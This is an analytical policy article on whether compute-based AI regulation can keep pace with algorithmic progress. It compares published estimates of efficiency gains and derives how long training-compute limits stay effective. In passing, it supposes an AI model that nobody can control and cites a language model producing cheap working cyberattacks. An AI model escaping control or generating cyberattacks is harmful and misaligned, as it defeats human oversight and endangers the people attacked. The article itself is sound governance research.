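# Hardware-centred and software-centred AI safety strategies: can chip regulation keep pace with algorithmic progress?

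## Why governments regulate chips, and how better algorithms weaken the rules

Hardware-centred AI safety strategies try to reduce AI's dangers by limiting, tracking or monitoring the chips that developers need. Software-centred strategies act on algorithms, on finished models, or on the developers who make and release them. Governments already use hardware-centred rules. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). These rules are based on the assumption that a dangerous system needs a lot of hardware. The usual objection is that algorithms keep improving, so developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given capability.

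### Inputs and stages

An AI system has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data is what the system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a working model, including the model's design and training method. Compute, or computing power, carries out those procedures. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add human talent as a secondary input because people supply the other three. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

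Developers need compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, the developer runs the algorithm over the data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Inference for all users combined takes up most of the available AI compute, but running a single copy of a model takes little. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Running the same model takes a single cluster with only a few GPUs.

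That gap explains why so many hardware rules target training. Once a model is trained, its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. The top open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about one terabyte in size, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment to matter too, but a regulator who waited until deployment would have to find small numbers of machines anywhere in the world, some of them held by thieves or hostile states.

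### What makes chips governable

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and the largest data centres need permits, a power allocation and up to several billion dollars. Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can stop others from using them, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and read their speed from the specifications.

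The chips also come from only a few firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had roughly 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90 per cent when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Barnett still calls the supply chain extremely concentrated in 2026 and says that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance.

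Algorithms have little of this. Once someone publishes a method, others copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original changes nothing. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, as follows:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
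|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements, and the top row has exceptions. Builders can put a data centre underground, and finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing.

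Training compute is also practical to regulate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that developers can estimate it before a run starts and regulators can verify it afterwards. A compute threshold, the quantity of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies, also spares small companies and university researchers, because the largest runs cost millions of dollars.

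Hardware-centred strategies include export controls on chips, compute thresholds, registries and identity checks that show who owns or rents large clusters, and monitors or limits built into chips. Software-centred strategies include restrictions on algorithm research, export controls on models, duties on developers to test and secure what they make, and restricted release. Some measures fit both categories. A compute threshold measures hardware use but may trigger a duty that concerns only the model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists the governance of cloud deployment alongside the governance of developers and AI agents. Cloud rules also fit both categories, because they regulate software through the machines that run it.

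### Effective compute

To say how much a better algorithm is worth, researchers convert it into an equivalent amount of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's error falls as the model and its training data grow:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, $N$ is its number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the remaining letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then treat progress in algorithms as if it had enlarged the model and the dataset. Between a reference year $Y_0$ and the current year $Y$, the effective quantities grow exponentially even if the real ones stand still:

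$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

The rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ describe how fast algorithms improve the use of parameters and of data. Since the compute of a training run is roughly $C \approx 6ND$, effective compute follows by multiplication:

$$C_{\text{eff}} \approx 6\,N_{\text{eff}}\,D_{\text{eff}} = C\,e^{(\alpha'+\beta')(Y-Y_0)}$$

In words, effective compute is the training compute actually spent, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data since the reference date.

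Suppose a law caps every training run at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given result each year. After one year, a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP when the law passed, and after three years, what would have taken $8 \times 10^{25}$. Developers can then legally train a model that would once have needed eight times the cap, without buying any more chips. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have had to cut the cap to $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by then. The halving is only for illustration; Barnett cites estimates of real progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

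The example describes the same progress in two ways, as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and as a rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both from data on individual models.

Cheaper chips don't affect a cap written in FLOP, which counts operations regardless of their cost, but they weaken any rule that relies on large training runs being expensive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021.

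### How far the requirement could fall

Barnett applies the objection to a regime that bans training above a compute threshold and monitors every large cluster. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models below the threshold, so governments have to lower it, which they could do by amending a number. The bigger problem is that small clusters, which nobody monitors, also become able to train such models, so inspectors have to check ever smaller sites. If a single consumer GPU were eventually enough, compute-based governance would likely become infeasible. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which fits what the RSA episode showed about published methods.

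Regulators therefore have more to monitor even if the danger stays the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start. Algorithmic progress could also speed up, because algorithm research is mostly intellectual work that AI systems may take over relatively early.

Lowering the compute threshold would bring more small-scale users under the rules. Sastry and colleagues want to leave these users alone, both to protect their privacy and because most of what they do is harmless. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many useful ones.

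Other technical changes also weaken hardware rules. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines methods that split one training run across many sites, which could let a developer work at frontier scale without a large data centre. Extra inference can also replace some training, within limits. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen3 model that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after a new technique made it spend more compute on each answer. Hardware rules may remain partly effective in this case. Barnett observes that if dangerous abilities require very heavy inference, the work may only be feasible on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

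### Wider access, higher performance

Sastry and colleagues concede the trend, and write that compute becomes "somewhat less governable" each year. How much this matters, they reply, depends on whether a rule is concerned with relative or absolute capability. The reasoning comes from Pilz and colleagues, who write the performance $p$ that a developer gets for an investment of $i$ dollars as

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

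where $f_h$ converts money into operations and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as hardware and algorithms improve. Hold $p$ fixed, and the investment needed to reach it falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Hold $i$ fixed, and the performance it buys goes up, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate the pair with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual, each of whom spends the same amount year after year. At the start, nobody can train a model with some Capability X. The large investor can do so after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X, because it benefited from the same gains. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, new capabilities tend to appear first among the few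 who own the most chips, and regulators can find those few.

Real spending strengthens the effect. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase among the top companies, and leading developers have grown secretive about their methods. Many improvements are also scale-dependent, meaning that they help more when more compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to such improvements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports experiments with similar results, but it also finds improvements that help small models and that chip controls are unlikely to stop.

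The leaders tend to stay ahead, but Pilz and colleagues describe several ways they can lose their lead. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which more compute gave the leaders almost no improvement and everyone else caught up. The three-actor example also assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves, but they can skip the training if a model's weights are released or stolen. A dangerous ability could also appear first in a smaller, specialised model. The original AlphaFold needed only $10^{20}$ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools could matter for biological weapons.

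### Relative advantage and absolute danger

For some purposes, a rule only has to preserve the leader's advantage. An export control meant to keep a rival's models behind the leader's can succeed even if the rival can do this year what the leader could do last year. Oversight of the largest clusters works similarly, as it lets officials learn of most new capabilities where they first appear. A lead can also help with defence, because the owner of the best model may find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

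None of this helps much when the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If a model can guide someone through the design of a pathogen, the threat remains even when someone else has a better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that still cannot easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. A model that nobody can control is a clearer example. The leading developer may recognise the danger and refuse to deploy it, but the cost of building such a model keeps falling, so someone less careful can eventually afford to build one.

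A cap on training makes the problem worse, because large owners of chips stay ahead by training larger models, which the cap forbids. Once they reach the legal maximum, anyone who can pay to train at that level can catch up. Pilz and colleagues see the same problem in a voluntary pause by leading developers. They say a pause is likely to work only while few others have the capability, and that an extended one may need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even these might fail.

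Against an absolute danger, then, a chip rule mainly buys time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute governance may influence "not whether but when" a capability spreads, and that society would have to use the interval to prepare. A simple calculation gives its length. Let $C^*$ be the compute that a dangerous model needs with today's methods, $C_u$ the most that an unmonitored cluster can supply, and $r$ the factor by which efficiency improves each year. Unmonitored clusters become sufficient after

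$$t = \frac{\log(C^*/C_u)}{\log r}$$

years. Cheaper chips raise $C_u$ and shorten the wait, while restrictions on algorithm research, if they held, would lower $r$ and lengthen it. Take a thousandfold gap between $C^*$ and $C_u$, and leave $C_u$ unchanged. At threefold progress a year the gap closes in a little over six years; at sixtyfold, the top of the range that Barnett cites, it closes in about twenty months.

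## How fast the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls

The range of threefold to sixtyfold a year that Barnett cites comes from studies of different periods and parts of training. The low figure covers language models up to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The high figure covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some gains from post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers. Catch-up progress matters most for rules on chips. It is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached.

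### From GPT-4 to smaller models

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score on the Intelligence Index falls. The index is an average of ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that the firm Artificial Analysis publishes. For a score of 20 on the 2025 version, Scher found eight models between March 2023 and July 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which scored 21.5. The compute required fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year, or roughly 150 over those 28 months.

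Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used an easier target of 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. Google's Flan-UL2, the first model in their data to pass it, took about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$, a fiftieth as much. That comparison covers only major developers, and including small developers makes the reduction close to 8,000-fold.

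Scher also checked his trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, an eleventh of what Qwen2.5-72B had taken seven and a half months earlier, and it scored higher on the tests. It also generated about seven times as much text to complete the index, because it produces long reasoning before answering. Some of the saving in training compute therefore came from using more compute at inference.

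The research institute Epoch AI instead held training compute fixed and compared capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. That implies progress of two to five times a year, well below what the Qwen pair suggests.

### Trend lines through the most efficient models

To estimate the rate, a researcher can pick a capability level, sort the models that reach it by release date, and keep each one that took less training compute than all the earlier ones. The researcher then fits a line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against release date, and the slope gives the yearly reduction.

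Scher did this at index levels 5, 10, 15 and so on. He gave weight to nine levels, six of which produced factors between 9 and 26 a year. The other three produced 70, 210 and almost 30,000. Taking a weighted average of the logarithms gave a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60, while the median over all levels was 16. MIRI also reports that, taking earlier studies into account, he expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

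The weighted average of 60 depends heavily on one score level, 45, where the factor is almost 30,000. The line for that level begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with, by outside estimates, much less compute. xAI had probably used an unusually large amount of compute, since algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25 but the median hardly moves, so the median of 16 is the better summary of Scher's data.

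*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same method to another capability scale and finds a median of about 10, with results ranging from 2 to 400 at individual levels. The researchers put this estimate in an appendix because they trusted it less than their statistical one.

### Statistical models

The other approach is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and time to many models at once. Ho and colleagues used the scaling law set out above, in which effective parameters and effective data grow every year. They had 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, which they compared by how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, two long-established test sets. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months,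 with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, so it fell to roughly a third each year.

Ho and colleagues' estimate is now historical, because its data end in 2023 and exclude post-training, but it still influences policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of two to six times a year, close to Ho and colleagues' original interval. Epoch AI has since used updated data to widen that interval to 1.5 to 64 times a year, around the same central estimate.

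*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses newer models and a simpler equation. It first combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It then assumes that

$$S = k \log F + b$$

where $S$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ describes how much extra compute helps, and $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same $S$ with $\log F$ lower by $\Delta b / k$. The compute needed therefore falls each year by the factor

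$$g = e^{\Delta b / k}$$

Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in compute but not in method. The researchers used twelve of Meta's Llama models, four from each of three generations, and got an average $k$ of 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so $g = e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. The interval for $g$ runs from 1 to 50, mostly because $k$ is so uncertain. Estimating $k$ from the Llama 2 models alone gives fourfold progress a year, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give twentyfold. The researchers could not explain the difference.

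They also tried a regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together, so it needs no separate $k$, and got 20 times a year. But developers bought more compute and improved their algorithms in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. A third version estimated $k$ from all models at once and gave only 3.5 times a year. The researchers expected this to be too low, because it counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute.

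Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the figures. If $Y$ is the horizon, $A$ the efficiency gained from better methods, and $\epsilon$ the percentage by which the horizon grows when a developer adds one per cent more compute with the same methods, then

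$$\frac{d\log A}{dt} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\frac{d\log Y}{dt} - \frac{d\log F}{dt}$$

The first term on the right is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the longer horizons. Subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the growth from better methods, about 3.5 times a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 37. Time horizons are closer to real work than most benchmark scores, and they reflect post-training. But Whitfill and colleagues advise caution, and they estimated $\epsilon$ from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

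| Source | Models | Method | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical model | 3 | about 2–5 (95%) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Trend lines | 16 (median), 60 (weighted average); overall guess 20 | 2–200 (80%, for the guess) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6 | 1–50 |
| | | Trend lines | 10 (median) | 2–400 (range of results) |
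| | | Regression | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Statistical model | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | none of its own | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The last row comes from a 2026 newsletter essay and is one researcher's best guess after reviewing the other studies, with an allowance for post-training. He calls the evidence shoddy but thinks it unlikely that such different methods would all give a rate of several times a year by coincidence. A tenfold gain each year would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which seems high because their designs do not look different enough to explain it. He attributes much of the progress to better training data, and some to a few methods whose benefit grows with scale. If he is right about the data, a rule that restricted only research on algorithms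 would miss a large part of what lowers the compute requirement.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a newer, lower rate of about 2.5 times a year, but this rate measures something different. Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so his main input is the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. That is more relevant to how many copies of a model someone can run than to who can train one. Tadepalli, too, finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

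### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress starts from a capability that already exists, while frontier progress is how far better algorithms raise the capabilities of the best models. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have worked at today's scale. Nobody in 2012 trained a model with the compute of 2025, so researchers have to extrapolate from small experiments.

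Mertens and colleagues compared the effects of industry-wide improvements and growing training compute, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Their regression explains each model's MMLU-Pro score by its training compute, release period and developer, and attributes the remaining variation to the individual model. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the sample, or about 3.5 a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods. Meanwhile, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which was enough on its own to account for the whole improvement at the frontier.

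*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes a larger share of progress to algorithms. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on its scale, and better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.3 of those units with no extra compute. The results probably differ partly because Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, for which they lacked data on inference compute. When they added ten reasoning models back, compute remained the largest factor but explained less of the progress at the frontier.

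Catching up is easier than leading because the leader has already shown that the result is possible and may have published some of the methods. Followers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation helps a follower match an existing larger model, but it doesn't let the owner of the largest model go further on the same budget.

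A regulator therefore needs to know both rates. Frontier progress, together with spending on chips, determines when a dangerous capability first appears. Catch-up progress determines how soon afterwards someone with a small cluster can train a model that has it, and so how long a limit on training compute keeps working.

### Objections to the high estimates

Each of Scher's trend lines is based on at most eight models, and some on only two. A commenter on his post argued that the method could not be reliable because its results ranged from about 1 to many thousands, and that two high-compute models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the outcome. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16, and the commenter withdrew the second point. On the first point, Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but most of the results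 were still well above threefold. He also noted that the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relies on only twelve models for $k$. The commenter accepted that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

Leading developers often do not publish their compute use, so many closed models are missing from the data. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have been the first model in the data to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute. If o1's compute had been included, Scher's line at that level would have started lower and fallen less steeply. The critic thought such gaps would more often make the estimates too low, so the direction of the error is unclear.

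The trend-line method also selects extreme cases by design, because it draws a line through the most efficient model at each date. Mertens and colleagues found that, after accounting for release date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. The trend line picks up some of these differences, which include errors in the compute estimates and may not reflect methods that others could repeat.

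Statistical models have the opposite problem of smoothing over real differences. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. This is certainly false, as Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient major developer gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption of equal methods could bias Ho and colleagues' estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

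Developers may also train newer models to do well on particular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make progress look faster than it is, and Scher accepted both as limitations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for benchmark tuning by comparing benchmarks that major developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning may therefore inflate the rate somewhat, but it probably does not explain a factor of ten.

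Whether to count distilled models depends on the purpose of the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them from its main result because their training compute leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Including them made little difference, lowering the central estimate from about 6 to about 5. However, developers rarely disclose distillation, so some of the models counted as undistilled may have been distilled too.

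Scher's figures count only training compute, but reasoning models also use more compute at inference. The critic thought this made recent models look too efficient. Scher replied that the cost of inference hardly matters for misuse, and cited a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about 24 dollars each. This is a good answer for tasks of that size, but a weaker one for tasks that would need many chips for weeks, which a small cluster may be unable to run even if its owner could afford to train the model.

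Scher also turned his estimate into a prediction that others could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index after about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, a model could reach 65 with as little as about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The critic predicted $3 \times 10^{23}$, with an 80 per cent interval from $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$. Scher's prediction implies a twentyfold reduction and the critic's a thirteenfold one, a smaller difference than their argument suggested.

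The forecast's date has passed, but current scores cannot resolve it. The make-up of the index has changed since 2025, as Scher expected, so a score of 65 now is not comparable to a score of 65 then. Someone would have to run the old version's ten benchmarks on recent small models whose training compute is known. The critic expected even that result to overstate catch-up progress, for the reasons he had given.

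### How long a limit lasts

The calculation for unmonitored clusters also gives the life of a legal limit. Let $L$ be the largest training run that the law allows, $C$ the compute that a worrying capability takes with today's methods, and $g$ the yearly factor. After $t$ years the capability takes $C/g^t$, and the limit stops working when that falls to $L$:

$$t = \frac{\log(C/L)}{\log g}$$

Take a capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP and a limit of $10^{24}$:

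| Yearly factor $g$ | Life of the limit | Extra time from a limit ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year. If a regulator set a limit a hundred times below the computing power a capability needs today, that margin would disappear in 1.2 to 6.6 years. At the central guess of 10, it would last two years, and the regulator would have to divide the limit by ten every year to maintain it.

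The formula requires a value for $C$, which is roughly known once somebody has trained a model with the capability but is a guess before then. If the guess is ten times too high, the limit fails earlier by the amount in the last column. The formula also includes only the final training run. A developer who uses additional compute for a larger teacher model, for generating training data or for long inference can do more under the limit than $L$ implies, unless those uses also count towards the legal limit.

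It also assumes that $g$ is the same for everyone and at every level of capability. The estimates mostly describe the best developers, and a group without their methods would need more time. Much of the evidence comes from modest capabilities, such as scoring 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and the compute needed for these may have fallen faster than it will for harder ones. Some innovations save more compute in large runs than in small ones, in which case the rate depends on the size of the run.

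$g$ does not have to stay constant either. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, new algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress. If that is right, a rule that restricts chips also lowers $g$, so its limit stays effective for longer. Automating AI research could have the opposite effect. In Tadepalli's simulations, it led to self-sustaining acceleration with no additional chips in 49 per cent of runs. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

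Finally, catch-up rates are measured while some developers are always ahead and others can learn from their models. If a limit applied everywhere and held, nobody could train a larger model for others to copy or distil. Developers could still use models from before the limit to reach the level of those models. Beyond that level, they would have to find the improvements themselves, and a factor of 20 or 60 would probably be too high. A limit in one country would not slow catch-up in this way while developers elsewhere keep training and releasing larger models.

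## How much computing power new algorithms themselves require

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a limit on chips also slows the search for better algorithms. The size of the slowdown depends on how much compute a discovery takes and whether methods that work in small experiments also work in frontier models.

### The methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure the compute behind individual discoveries. He chose two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because they were among the most capable open models at release and their developers had described their training in detail. He also included their predecessors, LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used or had cited as inspiration, and left out well-known methods that met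 neither condition.

For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate two quantities. Total operations are the FLOP used to train all the models for the paper, including test runs that left out part of the method to see what that part contributed. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the researchers' chips, listed in the table below in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Some researchers gave him unpublished figures, and he left gaps where he had too little information.

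| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces of words | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Network design behind most language models | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the network's internal values in a stable range | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a costly step in Transformers | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.5 |
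| ZeRO | Spreads a large model's memory across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Developing the Transformer took a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together have less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Developing ZeRO took far more hardware but hardly any operations, because a few training steps were enough to test it. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the results were as good.

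Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a legal cap on compute would have ruled out. The cap could limit total operations, for example to $10^{21}$ FLOP a month, or the hardware a researcher may own and use. A cap at the compute that went into GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

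A stricter cap would be very hard to enforce. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and unpublished early attempts, so the researchers used more compute than he counted. They may have needed less than they used, since people who are short of chips run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. He also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not study post-training. His figures also mostly exclude the later work needed to test a method in a large model.

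Total operations also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that took more than negligible FLOP, and hardware capacity across the list grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper hardware explains just part of the growth. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and $10^{24}$ FLOP. A cap at that level could slow research noticeably, although it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. However, researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more. Barnett found that teams with more hardware also used more operations in their experiments.

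### Methods that work better at scale

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, but a few mattered much more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures how much compute individual methods save. The researchers replaced the newer parts of a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with older ones. Most of the differences were small. A newer activation function, a simple formula inside the network, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient.

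The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four newer parts gave 3.43, but when the researchers replaced all four at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original. Multiplying the gains from individual methods can therefore overstate total progress.

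The Transformer itself made a much bigger difference. Its predecessor for language was the LSTM, a network that processes text one step at a time. The researchers trained both at increasing sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times as efficient at about $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

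The reason is that the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. For each design, the researchers fitted

$$L - E = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting text, $E$ is the part of it that no model can remove, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Suppose that the two models, with compute $C_T$ and $C_L$, have the same error. The Transformer's gain is then

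$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} = \left(\frac{A_L}{A_T}\right)^{1/\alpha_L} C_T^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1}$$

With the fitted values, the last exponent is about 0.39, so ten times as much compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the two values of $\alpha$ were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. A Transformer with the older parts had an $\alpha$ of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later changes helped small and large models almost equally.

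By extending these lines to frontier scale, the first version of the paper estimated a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, mostly from the Transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period.

The extrapolation is weak, though. Epoch AI points out that the largest LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, under a millionth of the $10^{23}$ FLOP to which the results were extended. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold. If the gap between the two exponents changes by 25 per cent in either direction while the result at $10^{16}$ FLOP stays fixed, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Nobody has spent years learning to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between them and Transformers. The evidence that Transformers scale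 better is stronger than the evidence for how much better, since Droppo and Elibol had found the same pattern in speech models in 2021.

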